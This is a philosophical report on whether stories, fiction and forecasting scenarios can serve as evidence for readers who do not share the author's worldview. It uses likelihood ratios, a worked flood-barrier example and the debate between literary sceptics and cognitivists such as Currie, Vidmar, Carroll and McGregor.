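# Narrative transportation and whether stories can be evidence for people who do not share a worldview

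## How a story could count as evidence

Psychologists call absorption in a story narrative transportation. It combines attention, mental imagery and feeling, and people in this state become less aware of their surroundings. Much of the interest in it comes from its suspected role in narrative persuasion, which is any change in beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour that a story causes. Novels, parables, news features and campaign films can all persuade people in this sense. Philosophers have argued on and off since Plato about whether stories also give people a reason to change their minds.

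It is harder for a story to count as evidence when the storyteller and the reader see the world differently. Every story relies on assumptions about how people, institutions and physical things behave. A reader who shares those assumptions may conclude that something like the story could well happen, while an equally absorbed reader who rejects them may conclude only that the author is imaginative. In *From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence*, Dillon, Craig and Tasker divide the uses of narrative in policy into storytelling to persuade and "storylistening" to inform. The same story can serve both purposes, so its success at persuading does not show whether it informed anyone.

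### Stories, fiction and scenarios

In this report, a story, or narrative, is an account of particular people or things over time in which at least one event changes their situation. This definition is close to the one in Flowerree's *Reasoning Through Narrative* (2024), and it covers both true and invented stories. For example, an account of the night the sea came over the wall is a story, but a table of storm-surge heights is not.

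Fiction is harder to define, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) reports no consensus on a definition. Many philosophers look at what readers are supposed to do with a work rather than whether it is false. A physics textbook with mistakes in it is not a novel, and a historical novel would still be a novel if its invented scenes happened to match real events. For Kendall Walton, a work of fiction has the function of a prop in a game of make-believe, like tree stumps for children who pretend the stumps are bears. Gregory Currie requires that the author intend readers to make-believe the content, and that the work, if true, be "at most accidentally true". Stacie Friend treats fiction and non-fiction as two broad genres with shifting conventions rather than looking for strict conditions. Tacitus, for example, put invented battle scenes into his *Histories*, which historians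 of his day considered normal. In this report, fiction means, roughly, a story that its author offers for readers to imagine and not as a record of fact.

A forecasting scenario is a detailed story of a possible future, written to inform judgement about what may happen. The word "scenario" has no settled definition. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of methods, criticises its use for any description of an alternative future, when a narrower sense would reserve it for stories. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, found that the field produced new definitions so habitually that they built theirs from parts of existing ones. The qualifier "forecasting" is needed because many scenarios are not intended as forecasts. The 2014 glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, reproduced on the energy modellers' wiki openmod, describes scenarios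 as plausible and internally consistent, but as neither predictions nor forecasts. An emergency planner may write a flood scenario only to test whether the evacuation routes work. Someone who writes a forecasting scenario wants readers to have a better idea of what is likely, though whether that amounts to testimony (telling someone that something is so, and taking responsibility for its truth) is a separate question.

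### The likelihood ratio

Evidence for a claim is anything that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

A ratio of 10 is strong support and a ratio of 1.1 is feeble. A ratio of 1 means that the supposed evidence is no evidence either way, and anything below 1 counts against the claim. To apply the ratio, one converts a probability into odds, meaning the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, and multiplies:

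new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* adds that likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence", so anything else that affects the answer was there before the evidence came in.

A reader of a story observes that a certain author wrote it and that it reads as it does. If the story is invented, its events can't be the evidence, because they did not happen. The story therefore supports a claim only to the extent that the author was more likely to write it, or to write it this way, if the claim is true than if it is false.

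Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, catches himself arguing about what a character in a novel could do, as if there were facts about that character to get right. He was entitled to say only that the novelist had chosen to depict the character that way. That choice deserves some weight if it came from the novelist's own best forecast, but it may not have. Yudkowsky warns more generally that "the requirements of storytelling are not the same as the requirements of forecasting". A forecaster can spread probability over twenty outcomes or admit to not knowing, while a storyteller has to choose one line of events and fill it in, and chooses partly to hold an audience.

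Currie's condition on fiction gives the extreme case. If a work is at most accidentally true, nothing about the world made the author more likely to write what is true than what is false, and the ratio is 1. Fiction may still be evidence, however, since Currie regards most works of fiction as a patchwork of invention and assertion, and a historical novel has to get much of its setting right to succeed as one. A reader can reasonably trust the street plan in a novel without believing in the murder. The reader therefore has to judge the ratio from what they know of the author and of how the story came about, because the label "fiction" doesn't settle it.

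### The flood barrier

Suppose a writer publishes a story in which a real city's existing flood barrier fails. Two readers, A and B, both want to know whether the barrier will fail within the next twenty years. Before reading the story, A puts the chance at 30% and B puts it at 1%.

A knows that the writer spent months talking to the crew who maintain the gates. A future failure can't have caused the book, so any connection between them has to run through something that already exists, such as corroded hinges, which would make a failure more likely and which the crew might have mentioned. A guesses that there was a 6% chance of this writer producing this story if the barrier is going to fail, and a 2% chance if it isn't. Both figures are low because the writer could have written about many other things, but only their ratio, which is 3, affects the result. Multiplying A's earlier odds of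 3:7 by 3 gives 9:7, a probability of about 56%.

If B also accepts a ratio of 3, B's odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. But B may well not accept it. A flood makes a better story than a barrier that holds, so B may think the writer would have written the same thing about a barrier in perfect order. In that case B's ratio is 1, and B's probability stays at 1%.

| Reader | Before | Odds before | Ratio | Odds after | After |
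|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 3 to 7 | 3 | 9 to 7 | about 56% |
| B, if B treats the story as evidence | 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 | 3 to 99 | about 3% |
| B, if the author would have written it anyway | 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1% |

In the first two rows, A and B give the story the same weight as evidence, and both triple their odds. The gap between them still grows from 29 to 53 percentage points, although neither has made a mistake. Someone who saw only the final figures might wrongly suppose that B had refused to listen.

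The last row shows a different kind of disagreement, which is harder to resolve. If B's ratio is 1, B stays at 1% however many stories B reads. If A and B differ only in where they start, enough evidence will bring them together, because ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Four stories with a ratio of 3 each, by writers who had found things out separately, would have a combined ratio of 81 and would take B from 1% to 45%. If the four writers had all read the same newspaper article, their stories would not be independent, and the combined ratio would be much lower.

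### Frameworks

A person's framework is their background assumptions about how the world works, together with their standards for what counts as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of inductive logic includes the assumptions by calculating every likelihood relative to a body of background claims. A doctor can learn about an illness from a white-cell count only because she already has beliefs about what that illness does to white cells. With other beliefs, the same count would have a different likelihood ratio or no meaningful one. A's figure of 3 likewise depends on beliefs about how barriers fail, what maintenance crews notice and how writers use what they hear.

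A and B may differ over the ratio only because B doesn't know about the months with the maintenance crew, in which case B will move to 2 or 3 on hearing of them. Or B may know all about them but hold that invented accounts have no bearing on engineering questions, and that inspection and load calculations settle those. More facts about the writer won't help then, because A and B disagree about what can count as evidence. The philosopher Robert Fogelin had disputes like this in mind when he argued that normal argument needs a background of broadly shared beliefs and, as *Rationally irresolvable disagreement* quotes him, "shared procedures for resolving disagreements". He thought argument can't settle a dispute where those are missing. Other philosophers reject that conclusion, but his description of what is missing fits B fairly well.

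A framework can also affect which claim a reader takes the story to support. Flowerree imagines telling a discouraged graduate student the legend of St George and the dragon, with the student as George and the dissertation as the dragon. The student concludes that giving up is not an option. Flowerree then describes a young woman with a poster of the same scene on her dormitory wall, who sees herself as the princess and concludes that her part is to wait for a rescuer. Flowerree attributes the difference to background assumptions, social scripts and the setting in which each of them meets the legend. Similarly, A may take the flood story to be about corroded steel while B takes it to be about cowardly officials. They would then need to agree on a claim before they could usefully ask how far the story supports it.

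Flowerree also allows that a story may be stronger evidence because of who tells it. Her own encouragement is worth more to the student because she has finished a dissertation and helped others finish theirs. Someone with that experience is less likely to tell a hopeful story to a student whose case is hopeless, which raises the ratio. She also grants that supervisors can pass on banalities without much thought, and that would push the ratio back towards 1.

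### What a story may change

So far, the discussion has covered only how a story can change the probability a reader assigns to a claim. Stories can affect readers in at least two other ways, and people who argue about the power of stories often fail to distinguish these effects.

One is to change which possibilities the reader considers at all. A reader might only ever have pictured the sea coming over the top of the barrier, but in the story a power cut leaves the gates open. The reader had never considered that possibility, let alone judged it unlikely. Coming to consider it is awareness growth, which is different from learning that something is true. The formula above doesn't cover awareness growth, because it only shifts odds between hypotheses that are already on the list. In practice the list is often incomplete. In the encyclopedia's example, doctors may not have identified every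 disease that a patient could have.

A story can also change how much the reader cares. B might finish the book still putting the chance of a flood at 1%, but write to the council about the maintenance budget that same evening, because B now pictures a particular street under water with people in it. The story has changed how bad the outcome seems, or how much B minds about it, and a likelihood ratio doesn't show whether that change was a good one.

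Flowerree's list of what stories shape includes the possible, the probable and the desirable, as well as the permissible, the required and the relevant. The first three are enough here, provided we keep them separate. A researcher who finds that readers of the flood story give more money to flood defences has found narrative persuasion, but can't tell from the donations alone whether those readers now think a flood is more likely, have thought of a new way for one to happen, or care more about the people in its path.

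Philosophers and psychologists who ask what a reader can properly take from a story tend to hold one of three views. The sceptical view, called anti-cognitivism when applied to fiction, is that stories leave impressions but give no knowledge of the world. Cognitivists hold that stories can give knowledge or understanding. *Storylistening*, a paper on public reasoning about climate change, takes this view without hedging when it describes stories as providing knowledge to those who listen "carefully and expertly". The third view is that stories widen what a reader considers possible, but that the reader needs other means to judge how probable any of it is.

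## The view that stories leave impressions but give no knowledge

The philosophical debate over the sceptical view is mostly about fiction. In "The Wheel of Virtue" (2002), Noël Carroll, who thinks fiction can give knowledge, sorts the sceptics' objections into three arguments. The banality argument is that the general truths people find in fiction are truisms they already knew. The no-evidence argument is that a work of fiction supports a general claim with at most one case, which is invented. The no-argument argument is that neither novelists nor their critics defend such claims by reasoning, as a historian or a philosopher would have to.

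The objections are harder to answer together than separately. A reader who already believes what a novel implies about people hasn't learned it from the novel, and a reader who doesn't believe it needs a reason to, but the sceptic says the novel contains neither evidence nor argument.

### Banality

In *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art*, Jerome Stolnitz (1992) could find no clear example of an artistic truth. Science, by contrast, has the inverse square law, history has the assassination of Caesar in 44 BC, and everyday experience teaches that summer is warmer than winter. Religion has "Man is the creature of God", which even a materialist can recognise as a religious claim. Stolnitz also noticed that people talk about artistic truth but seldom about artistic knowledge, and that although there are religious believers, "we have never heard of artistic believers".

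Stolnitz's main example is *Pride and Prejudice*, and Iris Vidmar (2019) sets out his reasoning in *Literature and Truth* before replying to it. The statement that stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep apart two attractive people in Regency Hertfordshire summarizes the plot and is true only in the novel. Leaving out Hertfordshire and the Regency produces a claim about real people, that pride and prejudice keep attractive people apart. But Elizabeth and Darcy act as they do because of the manners and families around them, and the general claim omits these, so it is no longer clear what in the novel supports it. The claim also doesn't specify whether it applies to all attractive people or only a few, and hardly anyone needed to read Austen to learn it. Stolnitz concluded that artistic truths are mostly "distinctly banal" and never add up to a body of knowledge, since nobody minds when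 two works contradict each other.

Vidmar replies that Stolnitz has extracted the wrong thing from Austen, whose readers should come to understand how pride and prejudice can keep people apart, for instance because a proud person doesn't go back over their own mistakes. Vidmar counts understanding as a cognitive good alongside truth, and argues in *Truths and Trivialities of Literature* that readers can benefit even from a work whose truths they already know. This seems right as far as it goes, since a man may agree all his life that pride blinds people without noticing that it is blinding him.

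The banality argument is also irrelevant when readers disagree, because what one reader finds obvious may seem false to another. Suppose that in the flood story the barrier fails because officials ignored the maintenance crew's warnings. Reader A, who expects that of officials, learns nothing new about them. Reader B, who thinks well of the officials, finds the same lesson contentious and wants evidence for it. Calling the lesson a truism doesn't address B's objection.

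### What literature is for

The best-known version of the no-argument argument comes from Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen's *Truth, Fiction, and Literature* (1994). Lamarque restates it with an example in a review of Currie's *Imagining and Knowing*. A critic may find in a novel the theme that hope springs eternal, and is interested in how that theme emerges from the book's particulars. If another novel has the theme that hopelessness prevails, the critic sees no contradiction to resolve and doesn't consult psychologists about hope before deciding which novel is better. Stolnitz had noticed the same tolerance of contradiction and criticized art for it. Lamarque and Olsen take this tolerance to show that readers go to literature for something other than truth. Lamarque suggests that being absorbed in a work, "through thought and imagination", may be reward enough.

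Philosophers still disagree about this. According to Vidmar Jovanović, Slugan and Grčki's (2024) *Introduction* to a journal issue on the book's thirtieth anniversary, Lamarque now argues that interpretation should concern a work's value and not its meaning. In the same issue, Nellie Wieland opposes the 1994 view and argues that literary fiction ought to compel readers to form beliefs about the world as it is. Vidmar had already pointed out that critics fault novels for crude psychology and simplified politics. Gregory Currie, the main sceptic of recent years, thinks that truth contributes to literary value and calls Lamarque and Olsen's position "extremely implausible". Yet he concedes much of it, including that critics who make startling claims about an author's psychological truthfulness "hardly ever argue for these claims".

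Even if Lamarque and Olsen are right about what literature is for, people can learn from things made for other purposes. English clergymen kept parish registers to record baptisms and burials, and historians now use them to estimate populations. Evidence also doesn't have to include an argument, as when a doctor learns from a white-cell count. But the registers are useful because clergymen were supposed to enter only burials that took place. If Lamarque and Olsen have described literary practice correctly, novelists are under no such constraint, because a novel can succeed by developing a theme well whether or not the theme is true. Their claim therefore helps a sceptic more as a reason to think that novels are poor evidence than as an objection in its own right.

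### The feeling of having learned

Currie's *Imagining and Knowing* (2020) makes the most detailed recent case for caution. In *Book Symposium*, an online discussion of the book, Currie accepts that fiction can give people reasonable beliefs, skills and sometimes knowledge, but he doubts the more ambitious claims. He thinks the philosophers and literary theorists who make them should have looked for empirical support and would have struggled to find it. In a review of the book, Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2020) quotes Currie's complaint that people who blame fiction for ignorance or bad behaviour have to produce evidence, while writers who praise its improving powers often don't even consider doing so. Currie says one reason to be careful is that "we want it to be true".

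He starts from the difference between believing and imagining. A belief that a real woman is unhappy is correct only if she is unhappy. But a reader who imagines that Anna Karenina is unhappy is correct if Tolstoy represents her that way, and no fact outside the novel could show otherwise. Lamarque observes that this starting point biases the case against learning from fiction before any empirical evidence is considered.

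People do learn from imitations and pretences. *Commentary on Fiction* (Gilmore, 2022) gives the example of testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel to find out what stresses the real one will face. The model is informative because it resembles the aeroplane in the respects that matter. A reader's response to a novel, by contrast, depends on the style and the author's qualities as well as the events, and Gilmore argues that readers can't easily tell how much of that response similar real events would have produced.

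Many readers are nevertheless sure that a novel has taught them something about love or power. Currie answers that a feeling of insight doesn't count as insight, and that we need some "confirmation that the learner has gotten it right". He suggests that the feeling arises because readers already pretend to be learning about the characters, and the pretence spreads to include lessons about real people. He calls the resulting experience "learninglike". Kjeldgaard-Christiansen considers this the weakest argument in the book. Readers who say that they learned something don't believe they were pretending, and Currie doesn't identify anything about them that would make them pretend.

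That objection is a good one, but Currie's argument does not depend on the pretence. It requires only that a skilful novel would give its readers a sense of insight whether or not its psychology was sound. The feeling is then about equally probable in both cases (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so the reader has to check the lesson some other way.

Gilmore adds that it doesn't help much if some of the lessons are true, because readers still have to know which ones. He also thinks a false sense of learning can be worse than none, just as someone who wrongly believes a medicine works is worse off than someone who doesn't know. But he acknowledges that if Currie's explanation is right and readers only pretend to learn good lessons from fiction, they may only be pretending to learn the bad ones too, which would weaken some of the evidence that fiction does harm.

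### Whether authors understand people

Readers might instead say that they trust the author. They might think, for example, that Tolstoy understood people unusually well, so what he wrote about them is probably true. Currie accepts a modest version of this argument for facts of history or geography, where a reader can have reasonable grounds for thinking an author reliable. He is much more doubtful about psychological insight. As Lamarque quotes him, authors "rarely have reason to fear" that anyone will pin down their views on love precisely enough to refute them. Unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, a novelist who is wrong about jealousy may never find out. The novelist may even win a prize, since publishers and prize juries care far less about truthfulness than scientific institutions do. Currie also suspects that critics who call a novel truthful often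 mean only that it achieves some vivid effect.

Novelists can also tell us what their characters are thinking. Currie says that fiction provides "an easily won certainty about mental events" that ordinary life never could. He worries that readers come to expect similar certainty about real people and grow too confident about what others think and feel. Readers can also become too confident about experiences they have never had. A prison novel may leave a vivid impression of being in prison, but a reader who has never been there has nothing to compare it with.

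Rafe McGregor (2020), in a review of *Imagining and Knowing*, has a sensible answer to this last point. Someone who has been in combat can read a war novel and judge whether it conveys what combat is like. This wouldn't show what a civilian had learned from the novel, but it would give civilians a reason to trust it that didn't depend on how vivid they found it.

### What would count as a test

Currie wants those who say we learn from fiction to show that we do, by standards like those of science. Elisabeth Schellekens, in *Book Symposium*, replies that he is looking for the wrong kind of gain. She suggests that asking what someone learned from *Anna Karenina* is like asking a friend what she learned in 1998. She thinks readers gain slowly and from many works. Someone might come to understand loneliness, for example, by reading V. S. Naipaul, J. M. Coetzee and Joseph Conrad and noticing the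 connections between them. What readers gain mixes with what they know from elsewhere and depends on what they do with it. Schellekens compares this gain to scaffolding that helps people organise their knowledge, and doubts that anyone could mark it right or wrong, as they could with what someone learned from an article on tuberculosis.

Currie answers that slow effects can still be measured. Nobody can detect the harm done by one cigarette, but researchers know something about the effects of smoking one to four a day, and they can separate the effects of smoking from those of age. He also questions whether the effects of reading accumulate. They may be more like the effects of eating, which keeps up a person's energy without making them steadily healthier. Some studies have claimed that a single short story measurably raises a reader's empathy. Currie points out that if every story did that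 and the effects added up, the totals would be impossibly high. Such studies have also proved hard to replicate, and his own project with the psychologist Heather Ferguson and the philosopher Stacie Friend had failed to support the idea when he wrote. He grants Schellekens that a study able to disentangle the effects of literature might cost more than anyone would pay.

McGregor thinks the problem is more fundamental than cost. If the effects of fiction take time to develop, a test straight after reading can measure only a very small effect. By the time the effect has grown, many other things have happened to the reader, and researchers can't separate their effects from the fiction's. He complains that Currie demands evidence without saying what evidence would be adequate.

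Another difficulty with the smoking comparison is that doctors agree on what lung cancer is, but people with different frameworks may disagree about what counts as a better understanding of jealousy, and would then mark the same answer differently. Schellekens's standard, that readers should keep putting their insights to the best possible use, doesn't solve this, because people can go on using mistaken views of others all their lives.

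All of this supports only a modest conclusion, since failing to find an effect with poor instruments is weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist. Currie draws a modest one. He hopes to have found some specific ways people go wrong when they try to learn from fiction, and thinks this "ought at least to moderate our optimism". McGregor stresses that Currie isn't an anti-cognitivist. Currie holds that cognitive value is part of literary value, but that nobody has yet explained convincingly how the learning takes place.

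Brian Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, finds even this too pessimistic. He argues that Currie misdescribes science, which aims at bold, imaginative discoveries and often overturns what had seemed secure. Boyd therefore thinks Currie underrates imagination and is wrong to contrast fiction with a science that is reliable because scientists test everything. He adds that fiction is also tested, by audiences' intuitions, critics' expertise and competition between storytellers, as when Joyce challenged Homer or the biologist David Sloan Wilson wrote *Atlas Hugged* to challenge Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*.

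Boyd is right that scientists need imagination to arrive at their hypotheses, but they then check those hypotheses against results they don't control. An audience's intuitions instead test whether a story fits what that audience already assumes, so a story can pass with one audience and fail with another. Competition between storytellers has a similar weakness. Rand and Wilson could each decide how things turned out in their own novels, so neither book can refute the other.

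### When the author chooses the outcome

The no-evidence argument is so hard to answer because Wilson and Rand were free to choose what happened in their stories. More novels wouldn't help, though people sometimes state the argument as a complaint that a novel offers only one case. If the barrier fails in ninety of a hundred novels about flood barriers, that mainly shows what novelists like to write about, whereas ninety failures among a hundred real barriers would be excellent evidence that barriers are unsafe.

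Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He notes that people who commit the fallacy treat a story as a historical precedent, as if its events had happened on another planet, though they don't usually believe that it is true or will come true. They may object to a new policy, for example, because it led to disaster in a film. Yudkowsky compares this to the way someone who has seen three zebras has a fair idea of what a fourth will be like. Three invented creatures of the same kind leave a similar impression of familiarity, although nobody has ever observed one.

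Authors also tend to choose outcomes that are entertaining. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an invasion of monsters, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Yudkowsky thinks that even a careful reader who tried to correct for such biases wouldn't do enough, because the story still starts the reader off with one detailed possibility among a vast number.

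He measures the problem in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. A very specific story might start with odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, so it needs 100 bits to reach even odds. After 98 bits the odds are 1 to 4, and five more bits bring them to 8 to 1. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the possibility worth discussing. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like a certain film treats the scriptwriter's choice as if it had supplied those 98 bits.

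Vidmar's account of fiction as a kind of testimony is the most direct reply. Many novelists do research, and realist writers especially try to describe manners, speech and motives accurately. If Austen reported what she saw, her novels can tell us how people behave even though her characters are invented. This is a good answer to the claim that fiction is never evidence, but it makes the author's knowledge the source of the evidence, as the months with the maintenance crew were for A. The collapse of the barrier in chapter nine adds no further evidence, since the writer could have made the barrier hold.

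Vidmar expects readers to use their own beliefs and experience to tell good informants from bad ones. But when a reader rejects the story's assumptions, those beliefs and that experience are what is in dispute. B will judge the writer unreliable for the same reasons B thought the barrier was safe.

The no-evidence argument therefore holds up better than the other two, at least as a claim about outcomes. An invented outcome gives readers no reason to believe a disputed claim except whatever reason they have to trust the author about it. Carroll and other cognitivists reply that a fiction can work as a thought experiment, which doesn't depend on real events. But Currie thinks the complexity and style of literary narratives make the comparison a poor one.

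### True stories

A true story can disprove a general claim, which a novel can't do. If B believes that a barrier of this design can't fail, one documented failure proves B wrong. The teller of a true story doesn't choose what happened, and a historian's readers can look up the sources and read other historians who disagree.

The teller still chooses which story to tell. Suppose that there are 500 barriers of the same design, and that we want to know whether each has a 10% chance of failing within twenty years or only a 1% chance. An engineer picks one barrier at random and watches it for twenty years, and it fails. That was ten times as probable on the first hypothesis as on the second, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Now suppose that a journalist waits twenty years and then searches all 500 for a failure to write about. If the chance is 10%, the journalist is practically certain to find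 one. If the chance is 1% and the barriers fail independently, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The ratio is then about 1.007, which is almost no evidence. The engineer and the journalist might both describe the same barrier truthfully and in the same words, so a reader has to find out how the teller chose that barrier to know how much the story supports the higher figure.

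## The view that stories convey knowledge

Many cognitivists no longer think that readers learn from a novel by picking out true statements, so they can accept much of what the sceptics say about invented outcomes. *The Two-Fold Cognitive Value of Fiction’s Imaginative Aspect* agrees with Stolnitz that the general truths people draw from novels are often trite, but argues that there is more to learn from the imagining that a novel calls for.

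Cognitivists have proposed three main ways stories could convey knowledge. A story might serve as a thought experiment, show readers what an experience is like, or train them to notice things they would otherwise miss. A reader who rejects the story's assumptions may be able to learn from it in one of these ways but not another.

### Stories as thought experiments

A thought experiment is an imagined case that someone works through to see what follows. Galileo used one against the belief that heavier things fall faster. If that belief is true, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold the heavy one back. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster. These predictions contradict each other, and Galileo could show this without dropping a stone.

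In *Understanding*, Catherine Elgin (1993) calls thought experiments "scientific fictions" and literary fictions "aesthetic thought experiments". In her account, experiments and works of art both draw attention to some of their own features so that people can look for the same features elsewhere, much as a tailor's swatch displays a weave. A novel could single out a pattern in people's behavior that is hard to see in ordinary life because so much else is going on.

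Carroll's "The Wheel of Virtue" describes one way a novelist can convey knowledge, which is to place characters who differ in a particular virtue side by side. In E. M. Forster's *Howards End*, Henry Wilcox is practical but can't imagine himself in anyone else's position. Helen Schlegel has plenty of imagination but acts on it recklessly, while her sister Margaret is both imaginative and practical. Forster varies these qualities while keeping the characters' social world much the same, and readers judge for themselves who is living well.

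Forster also decided what happened to all three of them, so it may seem that readers are only finding out what he thought. *Fact, Fiction and Fantasy* answers this worry with George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, in which farm animals overthrow their farmer and end up under the tyranny of the pigs. If Orwell had instead made the chief pig, Napoleon, an enlightened philosopher king and let the animals live happily ever after, readers would have thought that the ending didn't fit the rest of the book. They wouldn't have concluded that Stalin had ruled Russia well. According to the paper, readers look for other ways the story could end and find none, or only very improbable ones, and so learn that revolutions of this type end in dictatorship. To draw a conclusion about Russia, they must already know that its revolution was of that type.

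This is a better answer than an appeal to Orwell's honesty, because the support for the lesson now comes from the reader's own search for alternatives. But the search may also fail because the reader has little imagination, or it may succeed too easily. A loyal Communist in 1945 could easily have imagined a happy ending and thought Orwell's a slander. The same test gives A and B different results on the flood story. If the barrier held in chapter nine, A would find the book hard to believe after so many ignored warnings, but B would expect a competent inspector to have turned up by then.

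If readers supply the judgement themselves, they may not have learned anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* raises the same problem about science, where it is unclear how thinking alone could produce new information about nature. Harold's *Literary Cognitivism* describes Carroll's reply that some narratives are maieutic, a term from Socrates' comparison of himself to a midwife. They bring out memories, intuitions and other evidence that readers already have, and arrange them to support a conclusion.

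Working out what follows from what we already believe seems to be a real way of learning. Someone can know all the rules of chess and still not see that a position is lost, and Galileo's opponents already had everything they needed to refute themselves. Bayes' theorem leaves out this kind of progress because it assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. But a story that works only in this way can't correct readers' mistaken memories and intuitions, and it will be as persuasive when it draws on those as when it draws on accurate ones.

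It also tends to teach readers what would happen *if* something were the case. Suppose that the flood story makes A and B think hard about a barrier whose officials ignore every warning for ten years. Both conclude that such a barrier would have an 80% chance of failing within twenty years. Before reading, A would have said 50% and B 20%. They still disagree about the officials at the real barrier. A thinks there is a 50% chance that those officials ignore warnings, and B thinks there is a 2% chance. If the officials do listen, A puts the chance of failure at 10% and B at 0.6%. Their overall estimates are now:

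A: (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45

B: (0.02 × 0.8) + (0.98 × 0.006) ≈ 0.022

A has gone from 30% to 45% and B from 1% to about 2%. They agree completely about what neglect would do to a barrier, but neither could learn from imagining a barrier whether anyone was neglecting the real one.

Readers may also disagree about the imagined case itself. In *Is There Such a Thing as Literary Cognition?*, Plumer (2020) discusses the philosopher Mitchell Green's reading of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. On Green's reading, the novel depicts a society organised on hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, and the results are so bad that the reader should reject the theory. However, most of Huxley's citizens are contented, thanks to conditioning and a drug called soma. A convinced hedonist can accept every detail of the book and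 reply that Huxley has described a success. A reader who sees the society as a failure must already think that contentment isn't enough, which is what Green wanted the novel to establish.

Galileo avoided this difficulty by starting from something his opponents believed. A novelist who wants to reach a hostile reader could do the same. A flood story for B might contain only conscientious officials, and the barrier might fail because each reasonably trusted the others to have checked the hinges. B could then follow the whole case without having to think badly of anyone.

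Even then, readers' verdicts may not be reliable. In *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, Borstner and Todorović argue that recent findings in experimental philosophy, which tests people's intuitions about philosophers' cases, cast doubt on the value of thought experiments in general. They also reject Elgin's claim that fictions are thought experiments. If people's verdicts on one-paragraph cases are unreliable, their verdicts on a four-hundred-page story with a persuasive narrator are unlikely to be more reliable.

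### What an experience is like

In 1969 the philosopher Dorothy Walsh argued that literature gives a kind of knowledge that philosophers had overlooked. Gilbert Ryle had distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. Walsh added a third kind, realising what it would be like to live through an experience. Someone may know when a refugee left home, what she carried and how long she waited at the border, and still have no idea what the experience was like.

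In *The Moral Psychology of Fiction* (1995), written long before his more sceptical *Imagining and Knowing*, Currie argued that people decide what is worth pursuing partly by imagining how they would fare if they pursued it, and that fiction helps them imagine this more fully. He admitted that real experiments would be more reliable, but pointed out that they would do a great deal of damage. A reader can learn something about a disastrous marriage from a novel without living through one. Currie described the information that imagination gives us as "low grade" and easy to obtain, and warned that it is often hard to know whether one has imagined something adequately.

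The philosopher Catherine Wilson objected that Walsh gives no way to tell whether someone has learned what an experience is like. Someone who knows a fact can state it, and someone who knows how to swim can show it by swimming. Walsh thought it inappropriate to ask for comparable proof of knowing what an experience is like. McGregor, in *Narrative Representation and Phenomenological Knowledge*, finds this unsatisfactory, because if someone doubted that Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man* shows what it is like to suffer racial prejudice, he could only send them back to the novel, and would have nothing more to say if they still disagreed.

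McGregor therefore concentrates on a narrower kind, which he calls lucid phenomenological knowledge. An audience gains it when a story reproduces in them a particular experience of one of its characters. At the start of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo is in love with Rosaline. He meets Juliet and forgets about Rosaline, and so does the audience. A spectator who then realises this has learned what it is like to forget someone important, having just done it. Christopher Nolan's film *Memento*, about a man who can't form new memories, shows many of its scenes in reverse order so that viewers, like him, don't know what has just happened. Researchers could test these claims by asking audiences whether they forgot Rosaline or lost track of the plot. McGregor thinks stories that convey this kind of knowledge are extremely rare.

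The test can show that viewers of *Memento* are in a state something like the hero's, but not that the hero's state is like that of real people with amnesia. To find that out, someone would have to ask the patients, just as civilians would have to ask veterans about a war novel. The Rosaline case doesn't have this problem, since most adults have forgotten somebody and can judge how well the play captures the experience. But they also have little to learn from it, as is usually true of the people best able to check how a story portrays an experience.

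Plumer makes a different criticism, which is that McGregor defends a claim about all narratives, true or invented, and this doesn't establish cognitivism about *fiction*. For that, readers would have to learn something because the work is fictional. *Invisible Man* and Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* both draw to some extent on their authors' lives, and Plumer sees no sign that how much of them is invented affects how well they convey an experience. He also cites an argument that Primo Levi's memoir of a Nazi concentration camp, *If This Is a Man*, may create more sympathy in readers largely because it isn't fiction.

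This doesn't refute McGregor's claim, because he never said that the knowledge depended on invention. But Plumer's point gives readers a practical reason to prefer a memoir to a novel when they can't judge an experience for themselves. Levi was in the camp he describes, while a novelist who describes one just as vividly may never have been in one.

Harold's discussion of William Styron's *The Confessions of Nat Turner* (1967) shows how serious this can be. Styron, a white novelist, wrote in the voice of Turner, the enslaved man who led a rebellion in Virginia in 1831. He researched the book carefully, but few facts about Turner's life survive, and the records of the rebellion come from slaveowners. Harold raises the possibility that the novel worsened readers' understanding of American slavery, and points to a critical volume published a year later. Nobody alive in 1967 had experienced slavery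 as an adult, so no reader could check the novel against such memories. Readers could compare it with what formerly enslaved people had written, but then they would be relying on those writers rather than on how convincing Styron was.

A reader may also imagine an experience incorrectly even if the author gets it right. In *Empathy, Sensibility, and the Novelist's Imagination*, Bailey uses "sensibility" for what a person tends to notice and how it affects them emotionally. She imagines a meek lover of rhythmic gymnastics trying to understand a combative friend's love of ice hockey. The gymnastics fan knows the excitement of watching a favourite sport, but she admires sport for its elegance, while her friend admires hockey for the shoving. She can imagine loving hockey if she pictures the players pausing to wave ribbons, but her friend would not love that game.

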